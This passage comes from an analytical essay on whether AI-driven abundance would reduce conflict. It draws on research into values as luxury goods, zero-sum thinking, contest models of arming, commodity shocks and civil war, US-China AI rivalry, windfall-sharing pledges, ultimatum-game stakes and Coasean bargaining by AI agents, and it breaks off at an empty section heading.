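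Some preferences about how other people live are also admirable. An abolitionist in Boston cared how people lived in Georgia, and few people today think that society should have ignored her. Liberals usually answer that slavery harms the slave, while Lewd's reading harms nobody. This answer requires the framework to define harm, and people disagree about whether abortion, eating meat or a very strict religious upbringing counts. Any definition would settle many of the disputes that a thin framework is supposed to leave open.

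Prude might still accept a general rule that people choose their own books. He would lose his say over Lewd's reading, but nobody could force him to read Lewd's favourites. This is probably the best argument a liberal can offer him, and it works as long as he fears that people like Lewd could one day be in charge. If people like Prude are a secure majority, he has little to gain from the rule.

Sen suggested that liberty may depend less on rules for social choice than on people learning to respect one another's personal choices. He later argued in *Rights* (1996) that thinking about the paradox can be relevant to how people form their preferences in a society where people's lives are interdependent. If he is right, abundance could help by making people more tolerant, even though it can't resolve the paradox directly.

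### What richer voters care about

One reason to doubt that AI-driven abundance would make agreement easier is that richer people seem to give their values more weight in politics. Enke, Polborn and Wu (2025), in *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Behavior*, argue that voters treat values as a luxury good, meaning something people spend a larger share of their income on as they get richer. Poor voters may hold their values just as strongly, but they have to worry more about paying the bills.

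They surveyed 1,198 American voters recruited online, of whom roughly 500 were Democrats, 500 Republicans and 200 independents. Respondents first gave their opinions on five social issues (immigration, affirmative action, free speech, abortion and LGBTQ rights) and five economic issues (the minimum wage, taxes on the rich, taxes on business, health care and fossil fuels). They then divided 100 points among the ten issues according to how much each mattered to their choice of candidate.

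The weight on each social issue rose from 8.4 points in the lowest income category (below $10,000 a year) to 9.5 in the highest (at least $150,000), an increase of 13%. The combined weight on the five social issues rose from 42 points to between 47 and 48. The result held when Enke and colleagues controlled for age, sex, education, religiosity and the opinions themselves.

The effect of income is small. An opinion one step further from the centre was associated with 3.5 more points on an issue, about three times the effect of the whole income range. Nobody can know whether the relationship with income continues far beyond the range of the survey. If it did, a thousandfold rise in income would take the average voter's total for the social issues from 45 points to between 56 and 60, so economic issues would still matter a good deal.

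It is also unclear how much of the effect concerns how other people live. The link with income was strongest for immigration, affirmative action and free speech, and the first two are partly disputes about jobs and university places. The link was weaker for abortion and LGBTQ rights, which are closer to Prude's complaint about Lewd. Enke and colleagues warn against reading much into these differences, because respondents who gave more points to one issue had fewer left for the others.

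Voters can put weight on a value without being hostile to people who don't share it. A voter who gives 20 points to LGBTQ rights may only want the law to leave gay couples alone. If people with tolerant values get richer and vote on those values more often, a thin framework gains supporters.

### The model and the election data

In the model of Enke and colleagues, a voter's utility is

(1 − w) × material utility + w × values utility

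where the weight w increases with income. Material utility depends on her income and on how closely economic policy suits someone at her place in the income distribution. Values utility depends on how closely policy, especially social policy, matches her values.

Because w increases, the amount a voter would give up to get the social policy she wants rises faster than her income. If w were fixed, the amount would rise in proportion to her income, as in the example of Prude's payment to Lewd. Suppose that getting richer doubles the importance of the book to both Prude and Lewd, measured against the logarithm of their income. Prude will now pay up to 45% of his income, but Lewd wants 49%. The deal that worked when they were poorer now fails because Prude can't offer more than he has, while there is no limit to what Lewd can ask.

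The model predicts that values influence the votes of the rich more than those of the poor. Enke and colleagues tested this with American election surveys of about 18,000 people from 1988 to 2020, and with a separate survey of about 4,000 people on moral values and the 2016 election. In the 2016 data, moving from clearly liberal to clearly conservative moral values raised the chance of voting Republican by 60 percentage points among the richest third of voters and by 46 among the poorest third.

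In both datasets, rich people with liberal values voted Democratic more often than poor people with conservative values voted Republican, by more than 20 percentage points. This contradicts the popular idea that the people who vote against their economic interests are mainly working class.

These are correlations, and richer people differ from poorer people in many ways besides income. For instance, they might answer surveys more carefully, which would make their values seem to predict their votes better. But if that were the whole explanation, their economic opinions should also predict their votes better, and Enke and colleagues found no such pattern.

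The model's closest analogue to abundance is an extension in which everyone's income rises by the same factor. Nobody's place in the income distribution changes, so each voter's material interest in economic policy stays the same, but everyone gives more weight to values. If the parties' positions don't change, poor moral conservatives then move towards the Republicans and rich moral liberals towards the Democrats. Politics becomes divided less by income and more by moral outlook. Enke and colleagues call this extension tentative and acknowledge that it explains the movement of rich liberals better than that of poor conservatives, because poor conservatives' incomes haven't grown much.

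The correlation between income and many political attitudes is well established, but the causal effect is less clear, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, a summary of a large American experiment with cash payments. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports the results of that experiment, in which non-profit organisations gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. The larger payments left political preferences largely unchanged. They did not make recipients more economically conservative, although comparisons between richer and poorer people would lead one to expect that.

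This is a good reason not to assume that the 13% is an effect of income. But $36,000 spread over three years helps a poor household only temporarily, and we may learn little from it about people who know that they and their children will never have to worry about money again.

### Growth and tolerance

Some of the evidence is hopeful. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart studied how prosperity affects values using the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their beliefs since the early 1980s. As the luxury-good theory would suggest, he found that people say they care more about values relative to material concerns as they get richer. But he also found that the values themselves change. People who grow up feeling secure tend to be more tolerant of homosexuality, more supportive of equality for women and less hostile to foreigners. On this account, a rich Prude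 may care more about values but be less likely to object to Lewd's reading.

Forethought doubts that this trend would continue in a world with advanced AI, and gives three other explanations for it. The spread of liberal values might be an accident of who industrialised first and who won the big wars. Liberal societies might have done better economically, an advantage that could disappear once human labour has no economic value. Or countries might have adopted similar values to make trade easier and war less likely. Prosperity could still have had an effect, but each explanation is a reason not to extend the trend a thousandfold.

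In his 2005 book *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, the economist Benjamin Friedman makes a related argument based on growth instead of wealth. He argues that people judge how well they are doing partly against others and partly against their own past. When living standards are rising for most people, they see that they are better off than before, so they mind less about their rank and are more willing to be generous to minorities and immigrants. When living standards stagnate, even a rich society can turn intolerant. Friedman concedes that the Great Depression was a major exception, since Americans responded to it with the New Deal.

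If Friedman is right, the years when AI was multiplying everyone's income would be an excellent time to negotiate a settlement. But once growth slowed, people would get used to being rich, and a settlement that depended on their good mood would be at risk.

### Where zero-sum thinking comes from

The best recent evidence on growth concerns a narrower attitude, the belief that one group's gain is another's loss. *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 20,400 US residents between 2020 and 2023. It asked whether they agreed with four statements, about ethnic groups, non-citizens, international trade and income classes. The first, for example, was that if one ethnic group becomes richer, this generally comes at the expense of others. The paper combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1.

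People whose families had moved up the income scale had lower scores. A one-step rise from the parents' household income to the respondent's, on a five-step scale, was associated with a score about 0.02 lower, or a tenth of a standard deviation. The association was similar for rises between earlier generations. Immigrants averaged 0.47, compared with 0.52 for people whose families had been in the country for more than three generations.

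The mobility result supports the case for abundance less than it first seems to. Its five-step scale compares a family's income with that of other families at the time, so nobody would move up the scale if AI made everyone a thousand times richer.

A comparison across 72 countries avoids this problem. Using the World Values Survey, Chinoy and colleagues found that people whose country's economy grew faster during their first 20 years thought in less zero-sum terms as adults, after adjusting for age, year of birth and country. The effect is again small, since growing up with 5% annual growth instead of none is associated with a score only about 0.02 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. AI might produce much faster growth than that, but the data include no examples of such growth.

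Zero-sum thinking may also persist in situations that are no longer zero-sum, as Chinoy and colleagues suggest. Americans who grew up in counties where a larger share of the population was enslaved in 1860 think in more zero-sum terms today, whatever their race. The first people to negotiate over AI's wealth will have grown up without it, so they may bargain as if it were scarce.

People who think in less zero-sum terms tend to have more welcoming views on immigration, but they also tend to be less supportive of redistribution and affirmative action. Less zero-sum thinking therefore doesn't move people towards tolerance on every issue.

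The findings on zero-sum thinking and those on values as luxury goods are compatible, because they concern different attitudes. All four statements that Chinoy and colleagues used are about money. Growth could convince the father in the first example that his neighbours' wealth is no threat to him, and also give him more time to worry about their daughters. It is therefore reasonable to expect that people in a much richer society would quarrel somewhat less about how wealth is divided and somewhat more about how to live. Inglehart's work gives some hope that those quarrels would also be milder, but none of these studies shows that wealth makes people stop minding how others live.

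### When people run out of shared goals

Prude and Lewd would probably agree on much besides the book, such as wanting a cure for cancer and an end to hunger. But Forethought's MacAskill and Moorhouse expect agreement on such goods to fade once the goods are plentiful. This could happen even among people who want nothing from distant galaxies.

They give the example of two theories of what makes a life go well. Hedonists think it is pleasure, and others think it is getting what you want. At present both groups have reason to value good health, since illness is painful and stops people doing what they want. With much better technology, each group could pursue its ideal much further. The hedonist's ideal life might come to resemble undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any desires left to satisfy. Someone who thinks a good life is getting what you want could consider this worse than an ordinary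 life today.

People might also change themselves in different ways. Some would remain human, while others would enhance their bodies or move their minds onto computers, and people would take advice from AI systems with different training and personalities. Disagreements between neighbours, once about matters of taste such as novels, could come to be about what a person should be.

Better AI could reduce some disagreements by improving people's knowledge, even if it didn't make them any richer. As Forethought notes, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and they could use better AI to find out who is right.

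MacAskill and Moorhouse add that some of today's agreement comes from pressure to conform. People with very unusual moral views risk disapproval and find it harder to trade and cooperate with others. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when, under intense pressure from the US government, its president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now sincerely disapprove of the practice.

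Abundance would probably weaken the economic pressure to conform. A community whose machines supplied everything it needed would not have to worry about losing outside customers or employers, so it could keep customs that it would otherwise have hidden or given up. This is much of what pluralists hope for, but it would also give neighbours with strong preferences about how other people live more to object to.

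## Resource windfalls and the fight to control them

In Drexler's model, a party that chooses peace receives half of the enlarged total and doesn't have to guard it. But if no court or police force has authority over the two sides, each may need weapons to get any share, and a larger total could lead them to buy more weapons.

### A contest without a referee

Economists study this problem with contest models. In the simplest one that Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) describe in *Economics of Conflict*, two identical rivals want the same prize, worth P. Each buys weapons, and its chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined spending. A rival that spends G₁ against an opponent's G₂ therefore expects

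P × G₁ / (G₁ + G₂) − G₁

Both rivals are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average payoff. Disarmament can't last, because if one side had no weapons, the other could take the whole prize with a single gun. If the prize is worth P and each side spends G on weapons, an extra dollar of weapons raises a side's average winnings by P/(4G) dollars. Both sides therefore keep buying until that gain falls to one dollar, which happens when G is a quarter of P. Together they waste half the prize's value on weapons, however large the prize is.

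This assumes that each side can afford to spend a quarter of the prize. Suppose each side owns 1 today and the prize is 1,000. A quarter of the prize is 250 times what each side owns, so both spend all their present wealth, which adds up to only 0.2% of the prize.

Diminishing marginal utility makes rivals more careful with what they already own. The table extends the model to the utility functions from the break-even calculation. Each side starts with a wealth of 1, the winner takes the whole prize, and the loser keeps whatever it didn't spend. The entries show how much of its present wealth each side spends on weapons.

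| Prize | Linear (u = x) | Logarithmic (u = ln x) | Satiable (u = −1/x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 22% | 19% |
| 10 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 81% | 33% |

In every column, a larger prize leads each side to acquire more weapons, or as many as it can afford. Drexler gets the opposite result because a peaceful party in his model is sure of half the growth, while here a side must win to get any of it. Whether abundance calms rivals therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can guarantee them a fair share.

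Real rivals often spend less than such models predict. Dickson et al. (2022), in *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests*, describe a long-standing puzzle about why lobbyists spend so little to win very valuable favours, although laboratory participants often spend too much. But *Success functions in large contests* (2024) shows that the wasted share can grow in proportion to the prize if each further unit of effort costs more than the last.

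An experiment suggests that wealth people already hold affects conflict differently from wealth they might win. Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2019), in *The effects of conflict budget on the intensity of conflict*, gave contestants low, medium or high budgets without changing how much a risk-neutral player should bid. Bids rose between the low and medium budgets but fell between the medium and high ones, perhaps because winning mattered less to richer players. Abundance might likewise reduce conflict once people have it, but that would help little while they are still competing for it.

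The risk of destroying what they are fighting over gives rivals a reason to settle, but not necessarily to disarm. In another of Garfinkel and Skaperdas's models, two sides each divide their resources between weapons and useful goods, then compete for all the goods. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the goods, both sides prefer to divide them peacefully. But if they divide them according to each side's chance of winning a fight, each still puts half its resources into weapons to get better terms.

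A valuable future can make fighting more attractive. Rivals who settle must keep paying for weapons, while a victory now may permanently weaken the loser. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, predicted that open conflict would become more likely as the future became more important, and a laboratory experiment confirmed this. This is worrying for AI because a government that expects a thousandfold gain has a very valuable future to fight for.

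### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Colombia's civil war shows that income can either increase or reduce violence. *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas, 2013) followed more than 950 municipalities from 1988 to 2005 as the world prices of Colombia's exports rose and fell.

The price of coffee fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003. In places that grew more coffee, wages and working hours fell more and violence rose more. Guerrilla attacks rose by an extra 18% and paramilitary attacks by an extra 31% in coffee municipalities, compared with areas that grew none. With oil, violence increased when the price rose. A 137% rise in the oil price between 1998 and 2005 led to an extra 14% in paramilitary attacks in oil-producing municipalities. Local governments there collected more revenue, and armed groups kidnapped more politicians and community leaders.

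Dube and Vargas attribute the difference to who earns the money. Coffee farms employ many people, so when the price falls, wages fall too, and labourers give up less by joining an armed group. They call this the opportunity cost effect. Oil wells employ few people, so a high price gives armed groups more to steal without raising wages much. They call this the rapacity effect. They also considered whether coffee farmers had switched to coca, which might have brought drug violence, but satellite data showed no such shift in the coffee areas.

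In *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2021) combined 46 natural experiments in which world prices changed for reasons unrelated to local fighting. On average, price changes had no effect on conflict. But higher farm prices reduced it, while higher prices for oil and for minerals that people can dig up by hand increased it.

These effects are small. When the oil price rises by one standard deviation, conflict rises by about a hundredth of a standard deviation. The farm result is less secure than the oil result because it loses statistical significance under a method that allows the true effect to differ between studies. Ciccone (2026), in *World Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, gives the farm result some new support, finding that falling prices make civil war more likely by reducing producers' incomes, especially in countries that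 mainly export cash crops.

More recent work suggests that high oil prices partly shift violence from nearby areas to those with oil. Dreher, Pan and Herrmann (2026), in *Refineries, Pipelines and Petroleum Fields*, divided low- and middle-income countries into squares about 55 kilometres wide and tracked them monthly from 1989 to 2021. A typical rise in the oil price increased the chance of deadly organised conflict in a square with oil by about 8%, from a base of 0.69% a month. Nearby squares without oil became safer, although protests increased in both. The effect on organised conflict was stronger where domestic owners, particularly state companies, controlled the oil, and weaker where foreign firms dominated. This fits the rapacity explanation, since people who take over a state can also take over its oil company.

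### Is AI wealth more like coffee or oil?

AI wealth looks more like oil wealth in that producing it takes few workers once the chips, power stations and data centres are running. If AI also replaced most human labour, people would have less to lose by leaving their jobs to fight, just when control of the government or of a few companies had become far more valuable.

The risk of conflict depends partly on ownership. Blair and colleagues cite a finding that higher banana prices worsened conflict where large plantations grew the fruit but not where small farms did. If most households owned a share of the machines, the situation might be more like that of the small farms. But a dividend deters fighting less reliably than a wage, because a labourer who joins a militia automatically stops earning, while a shareholder keeps collecting unless someone cuts him off or the war destroys the machines.

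Data centres are also harder to exploit than oil wells. Rebels can siphon oil from a pipeline with simple tools, but someone who captures a data centre still needs electricity, replacement chips and engineers, and the previous owners may be able to disable it remotely. Model weights, the numbers that store what an AI has learned, are easier to steal. The owner still has them after a thief copies them, so theft might spread the wealth instead of transferring it.

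The commodity studies suggest a risk, but they don't predict what AI-driven abundance would do. They mostly concern civil wars in countries much poorer than average, and the price changes they examine are tiny compared with a thousandfold gain. Strong states can also use a windfall to buy off or deter challengers. Norway has had no war over the large oil fields it discovered in 1969.

### When a rival's gains become weapons

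Governments may turn down a profitable agreement because it would strengthen a rival. The political scientist Joseph Grieco gave this worry a simple form in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). A state that gains V from a deal, while its partner gains W, values the deal at

V − k(W − V)

where k measures how much it minds falling behind. Suppose a joint AI project would gain one country 2 and its partner 4. The first country should refuse if k is greater than 1. If AI makes both gains a hundred times larger, it should still refuse if k is greater than 1. Growth makes the deal more attractive, but it widens the gap in the same proportion.

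This differs from wanting a high rank for its own sake, because the state worries about what its partner will do with the extra resources. Robert Powell showed in 1991 that states can behave this way even if they care only about their own wealth. In his model, relative gains matter when a state could use its lead to attack at an acceptable cost. If war is too expensive, states can accept unequal gains.

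The risk of war can prevent a deal that would make both sides much richer. Suppose two states each have 1 unit of wealth, and a deal would raise A to 10 and B to 30. If military strength grows with the square of wealth, B would then have a 90% chance of winning a war for all 40. If the war would destroy less than a sixth of the total, B does better on average by attacking than by keeping its 30, so A may reasonably refuse a deal that would make it ten times richer. A can safely accept if the war would destroy more than a sixth.

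Duncan Snidal argued in the same year that worries about relative gains are most severe between two states and fade quickly as more join in. A country that refuses to trade with one of twenty partners may keep that partner from getting ahead, but it falls behind the nineteen others that keep trading. A race between the United States and China is therefore close to the worst case, though third countries with valuable chips, energy or AI companies could make it less severe.

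### The scramble before abundance

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* warns of a last scramble before the gains arrive, when the promise of abundance restrains only those who believe in it. But in the contest model, rivals who believe in abundance spend more on weapons. Early confidence in abundance could therefore hasten the scramble unless people also trust the arrangements for sharing it.

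*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that fear of a catastrophe may not slow the race to deploy AGI. Suppose there are two rivals, A and B, and AGI carries a 20% chance of global disaster whoever deploys it. If A waits and B goes ahead, A faces the same 20% risk and also loses the prize, so waiting doesn't make A any safer. The risk therefore doesn't affect the decision about when to deploy, however terrible the disaster would be. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which both sides rush ahead despite expecting a bad result, and finds that this region grows as the disaster gets worse.

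The argument assumes that B will deploy regardless of what A does. If A's restraint persuaded B to wait, it would reduce the risk. Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the choice before a race begins, in which mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from failure exceeds the advantage of being first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites another model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which a low risk of disaster sustains endless racing and a high risk rules it out. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to maintain, so much depends on whether each side can see what the other is doing and respond in time.

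American and Chinese policy shows signs of concern about relative gains. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, giving up sales to slow a rival. In July 2025 the Trump administration predicted in its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would "set global AI standards and reap broad economic and military benefits".

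Yet both governments have acted as though other things matter too. In August 2025 Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell China a weaker chip, the H20, in return for 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it, partly on security grounds. That December President Trump said he would allow sales of a more powerful chip, the H200, for a 25% cut. The contest model also predicts that rivals who believe in a thousandfold prize will spend nearly all their wealth on AI, and neither country is doing so. Perhaps their leaders doubt the prize is that large, or don't expect the winner to take all of it.

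Tan offers other evidence of a race, including the resignations of several safety researchers from leading AI companies in 2024 over commercial deadlines. The resignations are better evidence of competition between companies than of what governments would do.

### Drexler on uncertainty, inspection and defence

Drexler accepts that countries can still fear each other even after abundance has made them less greedy. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* points out that another country's wealth is dangerous only if that country uses it against you, and proposes ways to make that difficult.

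The article begins with uncertainty about who would win, which Drexler expects to persist until it is too late to change course. A government that races now in the hope of a clear lead later will therefore probably not find out in time whether it has one. This uncertainty is a good reason not to start a war but a weaker reason not to race, because a government that can't tell how far its rival has got may speed up to be safe. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also note that open conflict is more likely when the two sides have different beliefs about their situation.

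Inspection could reduce this kind of uncertainty. Drexler favours "structured transparency", in which rivals negotiate exactly what each may learn, so that inspections would reveal threats without giving the other side a list of targets. Software could remove secrets from documents, limit how many questions inspectors ask and when, and require several parties to approve access. For example, an inspector might learn whether a data centre was training a model above an agreed size without learning how the model worked.

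Finally, Drexler wants countries to use AI to design and build defensive systems quickly, in such numbers that attacking becomes pointless. He concedes that even without such systems, deterrence has kept the nuclear powers from fighting, but he considers deterrence fragile.

The contest model shows roughly how strong these defences would have to be. Suppose one side holds the prize, and a dollar of defence is worth nine dollars of attack. If both sides are risk-neutral and can afford it, each spends 9% of the prize instead of 25%, and the defender keeps the prize nine times out of ten. But when the prize is a thousand times what either side owns, 9% of it is 90 times their wealth, so both spend everything. To bring spending down to a tenth of their present wealth, a dollar of defence would have to be worth about 10,000 dollars of attack.

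Drexler's reply holds only if inspectors can find the capabilities that matter, including those in secret laboratories. Defensive systems must also be hard to turn into offensive ones. That is doubtful for computer security, where an AI that finds flaws for software owners to fix also finds places to attack. The systems must also be in place before either side has a lead large enough to ignore them.

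The likelihood of such a lead is disputed. Tan assumes that the first country to build AGI will dominate completely and the second will get almost nothing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that it is not obvious the winner would gain a decisive advantage, and that cooperation can reduce the risk that an adversary gains one. If that is right, governments have more time to build defences and less reason to panic about coming second.

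Drexler doesn't ask governments to stop building weapons in the meantime. He thinks a military build-up can support diplomacy if a government uses it to help its adversary see their common interests, without demanding concessions. He borrows Thomas Schelling's distinction between warning someone of what will happen anyway and threatening to punish them. The adversary may find it hard to tell a warning from a threat when it comes from a country with a growing arsenal.

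### Promising to share in advance

Rivals have less to fight over if the winner has already promised to share. Tan calculates that sharing enough of the prize with the loser would eliminate the suicide region. He also suggests making developers privately liable for unsafe deployment, though he admits that nobody could collect damages after an existential disaster.

In the simple contest, if both rivals can afford their preferred spending, giving part of the prize to the loser reduces weapons spending twice as much as giving the same part to charity. Suppose the winner must give away 20% of the prize. If the money goes to charity, the prize is worth 20% less to both rivals, and each spends 20% of the original prize on weapons instead of 25%. If it goes to the loser, the gap between winning and losing shrinks from 100% of the prize to 60%, and each spends only 15%.

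The best-known proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (2020) by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, is closer to the charitable version. It suggests that AI companies promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits for the general benefit of humanity. Under its illustrative schedule, a company would give away nothing from annual profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. A company with profits equal to 5% of world output would give away about a sixth of them. Most companies don't expect to earn that much, so promising early has a low expected cost.

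The leading developers have not adopted the clause in that form. OpenAI had a related rule from 2019, which capped its first investors' returns at a hundred times their money and assigned anything beyond the investors' caps to its non-profit parent. Its October 2025 restructuring dropped the caps and instead gave the non-profit about 26% of the company, with the right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. The public may still gain a great deal from that stake, but investors no longer have to give up everything above a fixed return. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that all the company's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. This could also be a very large sum, but the pledge does not cover the company's other shareholders or guarantee a share to any rival.

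OpenAI's change of rules shows how a promise to share a windfall can weaken as the windfall gets closer. People sign such promises most readily when they doubt they will win, and they have more reason to renegotiate as winning becomes likely. A court could enforce the promise against an ordinary company, but it would have much more trouble with a company or government whose AI had made it stronger than the court's own state. Rivals who fear that outcome would therefore want their shares before anyone wins.

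## High-stakes bargaining experiments and AI negotiators

Abundance greatly increases the number of deals that beat the present, but rivals who want their shares settled before anyone wins still have to agree on one. After a thousandfold gain in Drexler's model, any division that gives each party more than 0.05% of the total leaves both better off, so each can truthfully say that the division it prefers is a Pareto improvement.

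Their choice will depend partly on what would happen if the talks failed. Suppose one side starts with 90% of all resources and the other with 10%, both have logarithmic utility, and they choose the Nash solution, which maximises the product of their utility gains. If failed talks would destroy the growth, the richer side ends up with 80% of the total after growth of 50%, but only 57% after a thousandfold gain. The unequal start matters much less in the second case because the growth is so much larger than what either side already had.

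But suppose the growth arrives anyway, in proportion to what each side owns, and each side would lose only a tenth of what it would have had if they fail to agree. The richer side then gets 86%, however large the growth. A country that could build advanced AI on its own would be in roughly this position. Groups will therefore probably argue about whether the starting point should be today's wealth, what each could get alone, or an equal share per person.

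They also have to decide whose consent the deal needs. If 200 groups each have a veto and each independently has a 99% chance of accepting, the chance that all accept is only 13%. A group that knows its consent is essential can also demand extra, and it can demand more when there is more to divide. Removing the vetoes solves this problem, but then someone has to choose which groups to overrule.

People in ordinary negotiations often settle halfway between their offers. The economist Daniel Keniston and his coauthors found this pattern in bargaining over used cars, injury claims, rickshaw rides, houses and trade tariffs, at both high and low stakes. The habit might help groups divide energy or land. But the midpoint depends on what each side asks for, so a group could gain by opening with an extreme claim.

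### Rejecting an unfair offer

The ultimatum game tests whether people will give up a gain because they dislike their share of it. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) reports that proposers in industrialised societies offer 40% to 50% of the sum on average, and that responders tend to reject offers below 20% to 30%.

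If people treated a thousandfold gain the same way, they might reject it over an unfair split. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) used much larger stakes than earlier researchers had. Pairs of players in villages in north-east India divided 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 rupees (about $0.41 to $410). The largest sum was worth about 200 days' wages. The researchers nudged proposers towards low offers, because generous ones would have shown little about what responders would accept.

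Responders were less likely to reject a given percentage when the stakes were high. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a blog outline of the study, reports that they rejected more than a quarter of offers at 2,000 rupees but only one of 24 at 20,000, even though the average share on offer fell each time the stakes rose. With only 24 offers, the true rejection rate at the highest stakes could be as high as 21%, but the fall is still striking. The number of refusals at 2,000 rupees is also notable, because that sum was worth about a month's income.

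Earlier experiments used smaller stakes and gave less consistent results. Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016) survey them in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games* and find no clear overall pattern. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues found no significant difference in offers between games with $10 and $100 to divide. Robert Slonim and Alvin Roth had Slovaks play ten rounds for sums worth 2.5, 12.5 or 62.5 hours' wages. Responders rejected 17.1% of offers at the lowest stakes, 12.1% at the middle level and 8.8% at the highest, though the difference appeared only as players gained experience. In *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, Cameron (1999) had Indonesians bargain over up to three times their average monthly spending. As stakes rose, responders became more willing to accept a given percentage, while proposers hardly changed their offers.

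In a study that Karagözoğlu and Urhan describe, the average minimum share people said they would accept fell from 20% for sums between $10 and $100 to 10.5% for an imaginary $1 million. That average still implies turning down $100,000 because someone else was getting $900,000. The Indian villagers' behaviour suggests that few people would do so with real money.

These results support the abundance argument. Responders in India had the same reason to resent a low offer whatever the stakes, but they seldom rejected one at the highest stakes, when even a tenth of the sum was worth about 20 days' wages. A group offered a modest share of a thousandfold gain might likewise accept it.

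But someone who accepts a small share because they would lose too much by refusing doesn't necessarily think it fair, and may reopen the question later. High stakes also gave proposers in India a chance to keep more, much as A could press B to accept a tenth in Drexler's model. The result in India may not be typical, since Larney and colleagues combined 13 comparisons from ultimatum games and found that stakes had almost no effect on the share proposers offered. Their analysis did not cover responders.

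The experiments also raised the stakes without first making the players richer. If a villager with logarithmic utility were a thousand times richer, and the sum being divided were also a thousand times larger, refusing a low offer would hurt her no more than it does now. Ding, Wu and colleagues report in *The rich are easily offended by unfairness* that wealth makes people more likely to reject unfair offers out of spite. People may therefore be easier to satisfy when they expect abundance than after they have it.

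The game leaves out most of what makes a lasting settlement difficult. Its players divide money once. They don't have to live beside each other under the agreement, give up a shrine, or tolerate customs they think wicked.

### When the weaker side has no veto

In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other must accept the split. This is closer to the position of people who can't threaten a powerful AI company or state. Larney and colleagues found that dictators give a slightly smaller share when the stakes are higher. Extending their estimates to a thousandfold increase in stakes would imply that the share falls by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but none of the dictator games they analysed raised the stakes more than a hundredfold.

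Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's principle of epsilon-magnanimity is compatible with smaller shares, but not with shares of zero. Larney and colleagues cite an analysis by Christoph Engel, who found that people in dictator games gave away 28% of the money on average, but gave nothing 36% of the time. Since the money was mostly a gift from the experimenters, people might be even less generous with wealth they believed they had earned.

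### Coase's bargain and what AI would change

Real negotiators have to find one another, agree on terms and make sure everyone keeps their promises. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Séb Krier argues that AI agents could do all this for everyone at very low cost. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose smoke from a factory does $300 of damage to a neighbour, and a filter would cost $200. If the neighbour has a right to clean air, the factory will buy the filter. If the factory has a right to pollute, the neighbour can pay it $250 to install one, and both gain $50. Either way, the air gets cleaner without a regulator. But if arranging the payment costs $150, the deal isn't worth making, because the two sides would gain only $100 between them.

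Krier's agents would make it easier to find the people affected, negotiate with them and enforce the result. An agent would take into account that its owner minds loud music on Sundays but not on Saturdays. If her child had asthma, the agent could charge diesel trucks for using her street, and a truck's agent would instantly decide whether to pay or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needed to reach the hospital, everyone's agents would waive their fees. Ten thousand poor residents could jointly set a single price for accepting a factory's emissions.

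A pluralist settlement would involve many small conflicts of this kind, over church bells, calls to prayer or shops that open on a holy day. Groups that now fight over a ban could agree on payments and exceptions, and easier negotiation would also help people find moral trades. Writing for ARIA, a British government research agency, Obadia (2026) describes a similar vision in which AI agents faithfully represent people and negotiate for them.

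Hold-outs are harder to deal with. In Krier's example, a developer needs the consent of every homeowner in a neighbourhood. Each owner privately tells a computer program the least she would accept, and the program gives the developer one take-it-or-leave-it price. Krier says that owners would gain nothing by exaggerating, because they all receive the same payout and an inflated figure could prevent a deal. But if the payout has to satisfy the most demanding owner, she can raise everyone's payout, including her own, by asking for more, and she will if she thinks the developer would still pay.

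The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether a trade would benefit both, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. AI makes it easier to negotiate, but it doesn't remove the incentive to bluff.

Krier would also tax people regularly on the price they claim. At 1% a year, someone who said her house was worth $10 million would pay $100,000 a year. This would discourage bluffing, but it would be harsh on a monastery that really would not move at any price. Krier wants equal votes, not payments, to decide some matters, including the character of a neighbourhood, yet money decides that in his example of the developer. Groups with opposed values would probably disagree from the start about which issues belong in the market.

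A reader of Krier's essay objected that some of the effort and expense of bargaining is useful because it shows how much people care. AI has made it easy to send hundreds of tailored job applications, for instance, so employers now learn less from each one. If people could complain about a neighbour's customs without effort or expense, and might be compensated, they could likewise claim to be more offended than they were.

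### Efficient but unfair

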